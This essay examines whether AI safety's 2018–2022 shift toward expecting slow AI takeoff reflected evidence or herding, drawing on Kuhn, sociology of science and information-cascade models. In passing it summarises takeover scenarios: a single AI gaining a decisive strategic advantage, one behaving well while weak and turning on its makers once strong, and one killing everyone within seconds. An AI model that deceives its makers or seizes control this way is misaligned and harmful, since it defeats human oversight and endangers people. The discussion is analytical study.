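# Telling Evidence from Fashion in a Scientific Consensus: Sociology-of-Science Models and AI Safety's Views on Takeoff

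## The shift in takeoff views and the two explanations of it

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, including human extinction. It began around 2000 with a handful of writers and has since gained institutes, funders and busy online forums. One of its oldest disputes is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The field's founders mostly expected a sudden takeoff, but between about 2018 and 2022 many people in AI safety switched to expecting a more gradual one.

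Researchers may change their minds because of better arguments or new data. They may also do so because respected colleagues already have, or because funders prefer one view. These two kinds of change can look alike from outside. They are hard to separate in the case of takeoff because it was still in the future, so nobody could check the forecasts while opinion was shifting.

### Fast and slow takeoff

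A fast takeoff is sudden or discontinuous, with little warning from weaker systems. In a slow takeoff, which many writers call continuous or gradual, weaker systems transform the economy before the most powerful ones arrive.

"Slow" and "fast" first described how long a takeoff lasted. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, sets out this scale. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a different test in a February 2018 blog post, "Takeoff Speeds". Under his test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

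Even a "slow" takeoff would be very fast by today's standards. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), which works out at a little under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Christiano's slow takeoff therefore passes through growth nearly seven times as fast as today's before growth becomes far faster still. Tom Davidson considers "slow" a misnomer, as Alexander reports in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson's model puts roughly three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) and AI that can do all of them.

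By the same test, a fast takeoff would have almost no precedent in recorded history. AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for any time when the economy doubled over some number of years without first having doubled over four times that number. It found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, less certain, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify. The figures for such early periods are sparse.

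Some of the apparent change in opinion could come from the change of definition. A person who expects a three-year transition holds a moderate view on Bostrom's scale but may well hold a slow one on Christiano's. Christiano's test also depends on how quickly the economy absorbs AI, and his best-known opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, objects to it for this reason. Yudkowsky argues that regulators can keep products such as self-driving cars off the roads for years, so output might stay near its old trend until a very powerful system appears. Christiano's test would then classify the takeoff as fast even if the technology had improved smoothly in the laboratory.

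### From the 2008 debate to the 2021 exchange

The idea behind fast takeoff is older than the field. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) traces it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in the 1960s that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. The machines it designed would be better still, leading to an "intelligence explosion", a rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI. Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adopted a version of this as his default scenario, in which the first AI able to rewrite itself would improve so quickly that it would have, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world.

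In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts. Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades or longer and no single moment when the world changed. Yudkowsky expected the process to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on what one counts as its start. Alexander, who followed the debate as it happened, notes that Hanson had tied his gradualism to a forecast that the first AIs would be uploaded human brains. Machine learning then advanced much faster than brain uploading, so Hanson's position lost relevance for a reason that had little to do with gradualism itself.

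Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the sudden scenario its fullest academic statement. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, argues that three of the book's main claims depend on a discontinuous jump in one system's capabilities. The first is that a single AI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. The second is that engineers cannot solve alignment (the problem of making an AI's goals match human ones) by trial and error. The third is that an AI is likely to behave well while weak and turn on its makers once strong. The assumption of a jump had surprisingly little support, given how much depended on it. Ben Garfinkel, another Oxford researcher, said in an interview that he could recall no passage in the book that directly weighed a sudden jump against a smoother expansion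 (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*).

Christiano's post appeared on 24 February 2018. It mainly argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already matters a great deal. On the same day, Katja Grace of AI Impacts published a companion piece, *Will AI see sudden progress?* Grace (2018) wrote that the debate over sudden progress had been disappointing because people had so rarely changed each other's minds. Her remark implies that most of the shift in views came after early 2018.

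A year later, in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Richard Ngo (2019) presented the old thesis as the argument on which Yudkowsky and Bostrom had founded the field. He added that critics had since attacked parts of it, with Hanson and Christiano rejecting the very fast, discontinuous rise. Adamczewski described newer arguments that did not depend on a discontinuity. Christiano and Grace still treated alignment as the source of danger, but they pictured many misaligned systems spreading through the economy until human values gradually lost their influence. Other writers worried about misuse, wars between great powers, or competition eroding what people value. Adamczewski also observed that the newer arguments were generally worked out in less detail than Bostrom's.

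On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's post. The two then had a conversation, and MIRI (2021) published the transcript on 22 November. Much of the dispute was over analogies. Yudkowsky pointed to the step from chimpanzees to humans, the first nuclear bomb and the Wright brothers, while the analogies on Christiano's side were the Industrial Revolution, chess engines and the long record of world output. Alexander thought that both men were still, to some extent, choosing comparisons that suited them. But Christiano had argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies will be optimising for usefulness, and this convinced Alexander that the chimpanzee analogy deserved little weight.

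### How far there was a consensus

The case that there was a consensus rests largely on the impressions of people who were there. Hanson, in an interview quoted in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, said that more people seemed to have distanced themselves from the fast scenario over time. He knew the field well, but he had argued against that scenario for a decade and may have been quick to notice people leaving it. Adamczewski's account is firmer, but it relies on published arguments, and he said it was often unclear which arguments motivated members of the community.

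There is also plenty of evidence on the other side. In the 2018 post, Christiano wrote that lots of people in the AI safety community held views strongly opposed to his. In a 2020 interview published by Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel put the chance of a really large jump below 10%, calling the number somewhat made up, and said MIRI's researchers probably expected much jumpier progress. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a later set of interviews with experts, found the field more split on many important questions than an outsider might infer. Even Christiano, the leading advocate of slow takeoff, gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance, according to Alexander.

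That last figure shows why headcounts can mislead. A researcher whose probability of fast takeoff falls from 60% to 40% changes sides in a headcount but has moved only twenty percentage points. "Slow-takeoff consensus" is best taken to mean wide but incomplete acceptance of slow takeoff by the early 2020s, with substantial probability still given to fast takeoff. Intelligence-explosion views later regained some ground.

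### Evidence or bandwagon

The first explanation is that the agreement was evidence-driven, meaning members agreed because of arguments and data about whether slow takeoff is true. The second is a bandwagon effect, in which members adopted the view because others held it.

"Bandwagon" covers several mechanisms. In an information cascade, people rationally follow those who chose before them and ignore their own information, so later choices add no evidence. Conformity is a preference for agreeing with others, whether or not their views are evidence about the truth. Selection changes the mix of views in a field through who joins and leaves. Incentives work through jobs, grants and reputation, which may reward one view or penalize people for voicing the other.

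Selection is the easiest of these to overlook, because it can shift a community's views without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 70 of a field's 100 members expect a fast takeoff, and 200 newcomers then join, 40 of whom expect one. The share expecting a fast takeoff falls from 70% to 37%. Incentives can also make the public record overstate the shift, because researchers who think a sudden jump is likely may keep quiet for fear of sounding like cranks.

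None of this rules out good evidence. A dozen researchers might change their minds after studying the arguments carefully, and two hundred others might then defer to them, adopting their view out of trust in their judgement. An outsider would be badly wrong to count either 212 independent judgements or none. For takeoff, a mixture of evidence and deference seems more likely than either alone, so the sensible question is how much of the shift each explains.

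The older view needs the same scrutiny. If the founders of a field expect a sudden jump and hardly anyone writes down a detailed case for it, their followers' belief may have owed a lot to the founders' standing. The move to slow takeoff could then have been evidence correcting an earlier fashion. It could also have been one fashion replacing another, particularly as the newer arguments weren't written up in much detail either. Garfinkel had picked up the case for jumps mostly in conversation, and Grace remarked that the evidence on takeoff in general often seemed to be shared in personal conversations. This makes the shift hard to reconstruct, because it is especially hard to tell whether people in a private conversation were persuaded by a good reason or a strong personality.

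What caused a belief is also a separate matter from whether it is true. Most people accept that the Earth goes round the Sun because a teacher told them so, and they are right. A community can also respond carefully to misleading evidence and be wrong. Showing that belief in slow takeoff spread by imitation would not make a fast takeoff any more likely. It would mean that the agreement of so many informed people is weak evidence, so an outsider would have to go back to the arguments.

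### What would count as a signature

To separate the two explanations one needs observations that they do not predict equally well. A signature is an observation that is more probable under one explanation of a consensus than under the other, and its strength is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the observation if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Bayes' rule then gives the update:

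odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Some people who changed their minds can name the argument that moved them, as Alexander could with the chimpanzees. Suppose the probability of finding this is 0.6 if the shift was evidence-driven and 0.3 if it was a bandwagon, since people who follow a crowd often pick up its arguments too. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. Someone who began at even odds should move to 2:1 in favour of evidence, a probability of two thirds. Someone who began at 4:1 in favour of a bandwagon should move to 2:1 and still think a bandwagon more likely. These numbers are invented and reasonable people would choose others, but writing them down forces people to consider how probable the observation was under the explanation they dislike.

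Multiplying the ratios from several observations is valid only if the observations are independent given each explanation. For example, ten converts who all cite the same blog post should not be counted as ten separate factors of two.

Agreement itself is poor evidence by this standard, because both explanations are meant to account for a consensus and so make one likely. If its probability is 0.9 under each, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however sure people sound. The degree of agreement can be slightly more informative. When the published arguments are as thin as Garfinkel found them, careful people weighing them independently should reach somewhat different conclusions, so near-unanimity would be a reason to suspect a bandwagon. The actual consensus left MIRI unpersuaded and its leading advocate at one in three. This is slight evidence against a strong bandwagon but hardly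 any against a weak one, which would also leave dissenters.

We could learn more from the order in which people changed their views and from who their contacts were. A researcher who had little contact with Christiano's circle but reached the same view in the same years would count for more than another of his colleagues. There should be a fair number of such researchers if the evidence changed people's minds, and few if they were joining a bandwagon.

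## Kuhn and the strong programme on why scientists change their minds

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that evidence rarely settles a scientific dispute while it is still going on, so training, contacts and temperament always play some part in how opinion moves. Many readers thought he had reduced science to fashion. He denied it, and whether his denial was justified affects how one should interpret the shift in takeoff views.

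### Kuhn's sequence and his five values

In Kuhn's account, a mature field has a paradigm, his term for the shared examples, methods and assumptions that define normal work. Students learn it by working through model solutions, such as Newton's treatment of planetary orbits, and as researchers they spend their careers on similar puzzles. They set aside most anomalies, the results that don't fit the paradigm. This is reasonable, since every theory has a few and most go away in time. But if anomalies pile up in important areas, or the field's best researchers keep failing to resolve them, confidence drops and the field enters a crisis. Researchers then take seriously proposals they would once have dismissed. A revolution occurs when the community adopts a rival paradigm, and normal work resumes with new puzzles and partly new standards for solving them.

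Kuhn wrote that no proof could force the choice between an old paradigm and a new one, and that a historian would never find the point at which resistance to the new one became illogical. The philosopher Imre Lakatos concluded in 1970 that Kuhn had made scientific revolutions a matter for "mob psychology".

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn (1972) called this kind of reading a total misunderstanding. He agreed with the traditional view that scientists choose theories for good reasons, and he listed five. A good theory is accurate, so its consequences agree with experiment and observation. It is consistent with itself and with accepted theories about related matters. It has broad scope, explaining more than its inventor designed it to. It is simple, bringing order to facts that would otherwise look unconnected, and it is fruitful, leading researchers to new findings.

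These five values are not enough to determine a choice between theories, because each is imprecise and they often conflict. Copernicus's astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, since a stationary Earth was part of the accepted explanation of why stones fall and how water pumps work. Simplicity favoured Copernicus only if measured by the number of circles needed to explain the rough outline of planetary motion, which was one per planet for Copernicus and two for Ptolemy. Predicting a planet's position took about as much labour in either system.

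Chemists had a similar problem when choosing between the oxygen theory and the phlogiston theory, which held that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston. The oxygen theory explained the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which supporters of phlogiston had scarcely tried to do. But the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. A chemist had to decide which fact mattered more, and the list of values could not settle that.

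Two scientists who hold all five values can therefore choose differently without either being unreasonable. Kuhn thought this was useful because, if everyone applied one formula, either the whole field would abandon an old theory at the first sign of trouble or nobody would work on a new one long enough to make it good. Kepler had to prefer the Sun-centred system on grounds other than accuracy before he could make it accurate.

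Not everyone accepts that this answers Lakatos. John Norton, in notes for the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science Fall 2011* (2011), described the charge as saying that, in Kuhn's account, social or psychological factors largely determine which theories scientists choose. He considered Kuhn's reply deeply flawed. The reply seems stronger for long periods than for short ones. Kuhn called accuracy the most nearly decisive of the five values, and over several decades it has time to influence scientists' choices. Over four years, roughly how long the shift in takeoff views took, the weight people give each value may come from their teachers or their career prospects, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

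Kuhn also asked what better criterion there could be than the decision of the scientific group. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, give a reason to be cautious about that criterion. Scientists who share problems, methods and collaborators understand and trust one another's work more, but they also become less independent, so each new agreement adds less evidence even as everyone feels more certain. AI safety in 2018 was a small field whose members read the same few forums, so this worry applies to it with some force.

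### Do scientists convert, or do newcomers replace them?

The physicist Max Planck, who was gloomier than Kuhn, wrote that a new scientific truth wins acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Kuhn quoted the claim with approval, and researchers have since tested it several times.

*Planck's Principle* (1978), by David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond, examined how quickly British scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. It drew on the scientists' writings and compared the date each accepted the theory with his age. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, gives the sample as 78 scientists followed until 1869 and summarises the result as no effect of age. That summary is slightly too strong, because although age made no difference to speed among the large majority who had accepted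 evolution by 1869, the minority still holding out were almost ten years older on average, so Planck's view fits only that minority.

For plate tectonics, age at first had the opposite effect to the one Planck expected. The sociologist Peter Messeri (1988) traced 96 North American earth scientists through their publications. Those who had adopted the theory by 1963, when most colleagues still rejected it, were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. Younger scientists became quicker to adopt it only after opinion had begun to turn in 1966. Senior scientists were secure enough to hold an unpopular view, while junior ones waited until it was safe. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a work on the deep learning revolution, likewise attributes resistance to the position and influence of established researchers more than to age alone.

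Young researchers may still be more willing to try new ideas in everyday work. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, which covers nearly all biomedical articles since 1946, found that younger researchers' papers were more likely to build on new ideas. Teams with a young first author and an experienced last author were the most likely to do so.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studies the 452 of 12,935 elite life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. An algorithm that matches articles by content, ignoring citations and co-authorship, identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked. The study compares these with 31,142 similar subfields associated with elite scientists who were still alive.

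After a star's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years the outsiders' gain had made up for the loss. The outsiders' gain was largest, at about 38%, among papers that ended up in the top 1% for citations, and most of it came from papers that did not build on the star's work. Outsiders had apparently been unwilling to challenge the stars, who did not seem to have used money or journals to keep rivals out.

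This is good evidence that one eminent person can hold back a line of work without doing anything improper. It is weaker evidence about scientific revolutions, because the study covers ordinary biomedical progress within a settled framework. The study also measures what people published, so it can't show whether those who stayed away privately disagreed with the star.

To separate conversion from replacement, one can divide a change of opinion into parts. Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, did this for the topics of 23,162 works of fiction, using an equation from evolutionary biology. Applied to takeoff, with φ as the share of the field that expects a slow takeoff, it reads:

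R × (change in φ) = i × (φ of joiners − φ) − e × (φ of leavers − φ) + r × δ

Here R is the size of the field afterwards divided by its original size. The letters i, e and r stand for the numbers who joined, left and stayed, each divided by the original size, and δ is the average change among those who stayed.

Suppose 30 of a field's 100 members expect a slow takeoff. Ten members who expect a fast one then leave, and nine of the remaining 90 switch from fast to slow. Another 200 people join, 160 of whom expect a slow takeoff. The slow share rises from 30% to 68.6%. Newcomers account for 34.5 of those 38.6 percentage points, changes of mind for 3.1 and departures for 1.0. A headcount would make it look as if the field had been persuaded, though only one in ten of those who stayed changed their minds. Sobchuk and Beheim found a similar pattern in fiction, where turnover among authors mattered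 more than authors changing their habits.

When existing members of a field change their minds, it is a fairly weak sign that evidence persuaded them, since conformity converts people too. The sign is much stronger if the converts had staked their reputations on the old view and moved while most of their colleagues still held it, because such people have little to gain from joining a bandwagon. Messeri's early adopters are a good example. The early converts to oxygen are a less clear one, because many were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier, who may have been better informed than other chemists or simply loyal.

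If a field changes its view because newcomers replace older scientists, that is weak evidence of a bandwagon. Newcomers have nothing to defend and may judge the arguments more fairly than their elders, but they may also adopt whatever view they meet on arrival. Martins (2009), in *Social Effects in Science Modelling Agents for a Better Scientific Practice*, simulated scientists on a grid who choose between two theories, one of which is better. Only some of them do experiments. At each step, an experimenter learns from an experiment with probability ρ. Otherwise, the experimenter sees which theory one of four neighbours favours, but not how confident that neighbour is, and moves a fixed amount towards that theory.

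In runs where 1% of the scientists favoured the better theory at the start, retirement helped it to take over, but only when ρ was above about one third. The threshold comes from an experimenter who has one neighbour in favour of the better theory and three against it. The average push towards that theory at each step is

ρ + (1 − ρ) × (1 − 3)/4 = (3ρ − 1)/2

which is positive only if ρ exceeds 1/3. When nobody experimented and newcomers chose sides in proportion to current support, rapid turnover could still bring the whole community to agreement. Takeoff between 2018 and 2022 was uncomfortably close to this last case. Researchers could watch AI systems improve, but none of them could run an experiment on takeoff itself.

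In the takeoff debate, the most heavily invested people did not change their minds. Yudkowsky kept his view, as did most of his colleagues at MIRI. Christiano and Hanson, the best-known critics, had not switched sides during these years either. Garfinkel and Alexander did weigh the arguments in public, but neither had built a career on the idea of a sudden takeoff. This looks more like replacement than like the reception of plate tectonics. But Yudkowsky was still active and famous, and going by the study of star scientists, his presence should have discouraged people with rival views from entering the field, yet they entered anyway. They may have had strong arguments, or Christiano may have served as a second star.

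### The strong programme and the principle of symmetry

A group of sociologists in Edinburgh went further than Kuhn. One of them, David Bloor, set out four tenets of what he called the strong programme in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). Under these tenets, sociologists should look for the conditions that bring beliefs about (causality), explain true and rational beliefs as well as false and irrational ones (impartiality), use the same kinds of cause to explain both (symmetry), and apply all of this to sociology itself (reflexivity).

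Bloor's statement of the causality tenet explicitly allows for other causes of belief alongside social ones. He ruled out explaining a belief by its truth, as if true beliefs arose by themselves and only mistakes needed a causal explanation. Critics often take the programme to be more extreme than this. Martins, for example, describes it as holding that all scientific knowledge comes only from social effects.

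The symmetry principle makes it hard to separate evidence from fashion. A historian who favours slow takeoff might write that people once expected a sudden jump because Yudkowsky was charismatic, and stopped expecting it because Christiano had better arguments. Bloor would object that this explains one belief by psychology and the other by logic. People who followed Yudkowsky in 2008 had read long arguments and found them convincing, while those who followed Christiano ten years later had heard of his post from people they trusted and had learned somewhere to regard the history of economic growth as relevant to AI. On this view, evidence and fashion are not two kinds of cause, because evidence persuades only people who notice it and have learned to give it weight, and people who follow a fashion usually have reasons.

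The historian Paul Forman made the best-known case for this type of explanation in 1971. He argued that after Germany's defeat in 1918, its educated public turned against science, particularly the idea that every event has a determining cause. Oswald Spengler's bestseller *The Decline of the West* treated causality as the mark of a dying civilisation. Physicists who had enjoyed great prestige now met hostility. Between about 1919 and 1925, several of them, including Walther Nernst and Erwin Schrödinger, questioned strict causality in public lectures. Quantum mechanics, which gave physicists their strongest reason to abandon strict causality, was developed only in 1925 and 1926. Forman concluded that they had adapted their beliefs to their audience before physics required it.

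Critics attacked both the timing and the geography. John Hendry replied in 1980 that physicists had good reasons within physics to doubt causality well before 1925. Einstein's 1916 work on radiation, for instance, gave only the probability that an atom would emit light at a given time. Michael Stöltzner later stressed that Franz Exner had doubted determinism in Vienna before the war, so the idea could arise without the Weimar Republic. Niels Bohr, who did as much as anyone to loosen causality in atomic physics, worked in Copenhagen. The lectures also may not show what physicists believed, since a speaker on a ceremonial occasion may borrow the audience's language without changing his mind.

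Forman probably partly explained how German physicists presented the issue, and perhaps why some of them welcomed the loss of causality, but he did not show that the culture produced the change in physics. Both sides in this dispute relied on comparing dates, places and audiences, which they could do without first deciding which beliefs were rational.

Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, attacked symmetry in 1981. He agreed that sociologists should look for the causes of all beliefs, but he saw no reason why the causes should be of one kind. Scientists in other fields find different causes for different effects, and whether careful and careless beliefs arise in the same way should be researched rather than assumed. Someone who checks the data before believing a theory, for example, forms the belief through a different process from someone who copies a neighbour.

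Bloor replied in the same year that reasoning is a natural process with causes, and that people on every side of a dispute do it. A community's shared standard of good reasoning also needs explaining. Bloor was right about reasoning in general, since Ptolemy's followers reasoned as carefully as Copernicus's. But his reply doesn't refute Laudan's point about checking. Checking and copying are both natural processes, but the difference between them matters to an outsider because checking would probably have led to a different belief if the data had been different.

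### Whether AI safety had a paradigm to change

Kuhn's paradigms rest on achievements that a whole field treats as models. Before 2018, AI safety had a founding argument, some vivid thought experiments and a set of mathematical problems at MIRI, but few problems that everyone agreed were solved. Its leading figures were still arguing from first principles, which Kuhn considered typical of fields that do not yet have a paradigm. The change in takeoff views was therefore probably not a revolution in Kuhn's sense.

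AI research went through something like a revolution. Duede and Evans describe how symbolic AI, based on explicit rules and logic, dominated for decades, partly because it suited the computers of the time. Neural networks took over once there was enough computing power and data. It is easier to imagine a symbolic AI rewriting its own source code than a system whose abilities come largely from training on huge amounts of data. Even Yudkowsky granted, in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn, leans a little more towards the gradual path. This is a respectable reason to change one's mind somewhat, and people could have arrived at it independently.

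The anomalies are harder to identify. The obvious candidate is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which could do many things passably before any AI could do everything well. Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He wrote that after any fast takeoff, one will be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed it, perhaps including GPT-3, but that GPT-3 was not transforming society. He also cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an anomaly for the slow-takeoff view, because it contained little new technology and yet broke the trend in playing strength. The history of other technologies did not settle the matter either. AI Impacts found ten large jumps in 38 technological trends, but it had looked for trends likely to contain them.

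The dates don't fit a crisis brought on by anomalies. Christiano's post appeared more than two years before GPT-3, and Adamczewski was already describing a change in the field's arguments in 2019. GPT-3 cannot have started the shift, though it may have helped the gradual view spread.

Kuhn's five values fit the case better. Slow takeoff was consistent with what economists knew about new technologies. Fast takeoff had the broader scope, since its defenders wanted one account of intelligence to cover both human evolution and machines. Accuracy gave little guidance about an event that had not happened. Fruitfulness favoured slow takeoff, because people who expect useful weaker systems can experiment on them and make forecasts that can be checked within a few years. That work also produces papers, jobs and grants, so a researcher may be drawn to slow takeoff because it is fruitful in Kuhn's sense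 or because it is good for their career, and quite possibly could not tell which.

### The dispute over the word "slow"

Kuhn thought supporters of rival paradigms often talk past each other because the same words mean different things to them. Astronomers before Copernicus, for example, used the word "planet" for the Sun but not for the Earth. Kuhn called this incommensurability, the lack of a common measure. The dispute over "slow" takeoff looks at first like a small example of it.

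Christiano had written that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from 2021. The effects come sooner only if one counts back from the day superintelligence becomes possible, and the two sides disagree about when that will be. Christiano had also described Yudkowsky's view of a fast takeoff as economic growth leaping from 3% a year to 3,000%. Yudkowsky rejected this description. He expected growth to stay at around 5% until an AI killed everyone within seconds, so that no economist would ever record the leap.

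Incommensurability is too strong a name for this failure of communication, because the two men could agree on an observation that would prove one of them wrong, and so had a common measure. Both understood Christiano's test, which was based on the doubling of world output. Yudkowsky was willing to apply it, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as a doubling within one year, and he predicted that no four-year doubling would come before it.

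They disagreed more deeply about what counts as a "slightly worse" AI. Christiano expected a system just short of incredible power to affect the world nearly as much. Yudkowsky replied that a precursor can contain 95% of the technology and have almost none of the impact. An hour before physicists in Chicago achieved the first nuclear chain reaction, their pile was almost critical but produced very little power. So Yudkowsky could accept that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI and still expect only hours between them. Because people with either view could agree with Christiano's sentence, anyone counting converts would need to ask what people think the weaker systems will do, and for how long.

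### Evidence as one cause among several

Symmetry rules out assuming that evidence persuaded whichever side one agrees with, but it is still worth asking how far evidence drove the shift. Evidence can be one cause of a belief alongside trust, training and money, and one can study how much it contributed by asking what would have happened if the evidence had been different.

Suppose AI progress between 2018 and 2022 had come in a few enormous jumps, with little in between. If most of the people who came to expect a slow takeoff would have done so anyway, the evidence from AI had little influence on them, however often they cited it. If most would have come to expect a fast takeoff instead, the evidence mattered a great deal, even though they also trusted Christiano and worked for people who agreed with him. We can't observe what they would have concluded, but people encountered different parts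 of the evidence at different times, so we can compare their responses. Alexander gave less weight to the chimpanzee analogy after reading Christiano's objection to it. If the objection itself was persuasive, readers who disliked Christiano should also have given the analogy less weight, and admirers who never came across the objection should have changed their views less.

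## Mathematical models and laboratory experiments on herding

An admirer who adopts Christiano's view without encountering his arguments may still be reasoning well, because Christiano has thought about the subject for years and the admirer's own judgment could easily be mistaken. But if enough people reason this way, a community can settle on the wrong answer even though everyone in it is rational, wants the truth and has some evidence. In the early 1990s, economists worked out how this happens.

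### How a cascade starts

Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch (1992) presented the best-known model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In its simplest form, people choose in turn between two options. For example, researchers might declare one after another for slow or fast takeoff, with the two equally likely beforehand. Each researcher has a private signal, a piece of evidence that points to the right answer with probability 0.7. Researchers hear the earlier declarations but not the signals behind them. They then declare for whichever answer seems more probable, and toss a coin if neither does.

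Suppose slow takeoff is in fact correct. Ann speaks first and has only her own signal to go on, so she says "slow" with probability 0.7. Bob can infer her signal from what she says. If his own signal agrees with hers, he repeats her answer. If it doesn't, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin. After two people, the probabilities are:

both say slow: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595

both say fast: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195

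they disagree: 1 − 0.595 − 0.195 = 0.21

Carol speaks third. If Ann and Bob both said "slow", the odds in favour of slow are 0.595/0.195, or about 3 to 1. If Carol's own signal points to fast, it multiplies these odds by 0.3/0.7, which leaves 1.3 to 1. Slow is still more likely, at 57%, so Carol says "slow" whatever her signal. The next person therefore learns nothing from her declaration, and he and everyone after him face the same choice she did. This is an information cascade. If Ann and Bob had both said "fast", a wrong cascade would have started in the same way.

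If Ann and Bob disagree, their signals cancel out and Carol starts afresh. The chance that no cascade has begun is 0.21 after two people, 0.04 after four and 0.0004 after ten. A cascade is therefore almost certain in the end, and the probability that it is correct is

0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195) = 0.753

So about one cascade in four is wrong, and the thousandth researcher is only five percentage points more likely to be right than someone who used only their own signal. By contrast, a majority vote among 25 researchers who each reported their own signal would be right about 98% of the time. The community had enough evidence to answer the question, but only the first few declarations conveyed any of it to others.

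For signals of any accuracy p, the chance of a correct cascade is p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey by some of the same economists, compares the gain from seeing only earlier people's choices with the gain from seeing all their signals. Seeing only the choices always yields less than half the gain from seeing the signals, and less than a fifth when signals are 70% accurate.

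### What changes the result

Cascades depend on people giving one-word answers that leave out most of what they know. If Ann instead says "70% slow", Bob will say "84% slow" if his signal agrees with hers and "50%" if it doesn't, so Carol can work out both signals. If everyone keeps reporting probabilities, no signal is lost and the group gets closer to the truth over time.

Rounding can bring the problem back. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider people whose penalty is the squared distance between their answer and the truth, which is scored as 0 or 1. When signals are 70% accurate, allowing a halfway answer as well as 0 and 1 makes matters worse. Ann, who answers first, has an expected penalty of 0.3 if she follows her signal but 0.25 if she says "even odds", so she says "even odds" whatever she has seen, and everyone copies her. With five evenly spaced answers, the typical error drops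 from 0.5 to below 0.2. But if signals are only 51% accurate, even 49 possible answers do no better than three. Evidence about takeoff is weak, so a researcher who answers "about fifty-fifty" may be leaving out much of the evidence they have.

Publishing reasons along with conclusions is a more thorough remedy, because later readers can add their own evidence to all the earlier evidence. It works only to the extent that the reasons differ, since someone who restates Ann's argument in new words increases the number of supporters without adding evidence.

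Unequal expertise can make a community less accurate. If Ann's signal is 71% accurate and everyone else's is 70%, Bob defers to her when they disagree instead of tossing a coin. Everyone after him defers to her too, so the whole field is right 71% of the time instead of 75%. An expert who is right more than 75% of the time would improve on the basic result, but it is hard to know who is that good when nobody has ever settled a question of this kind. In the Sanhedrin, the high court of the ancient Hebrews, judges voted in reverse order of seniority, which stopped junior judges from copying senior ones. The order was nearly the opposite in AI safety, where the founders spoke first and at great length.

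The option to verify a claim also matters. In a model by Cheredina and Lukyanov (2025), in *False Cascades and the Cost of Truth*, a researcher can pay a cost c to investigate. If the claim is true, the investigation turns up public proof with probability p. If it is false, there is no proof to find. Being right is worth 1 to the researcher, and publishing a proof is worth a further V. Now take a field that is on the edge of rejecting a claim, and a researcher whose own signal favours it, so that she thinks it as likely true as false. She investigates if

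½ × p × (1 + V) ≥ c

The left side is the probability that the claim is true and she finds the proof, multiplied by the value of success. A failed search loses her only c, because she can then bet against the claim and be right as often as if she had guessed. With p = 0.5 and V = 1, she would search if c were at most half the value of being right.

A single published proof ends a wrong cascade at once, but only if the field has rejected something true. A field that has accepted something false has to learn from researchers who searched for proof, found none and changed sides, which is much weaker evidence. Nobody could have found proof about takeoff itself between 2018 and 2022, so p was effectively zero. Some of the premises were easier to check, and AI Impacts did check whether technologies have often advanced in jumps.

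### Why cascades are fragile

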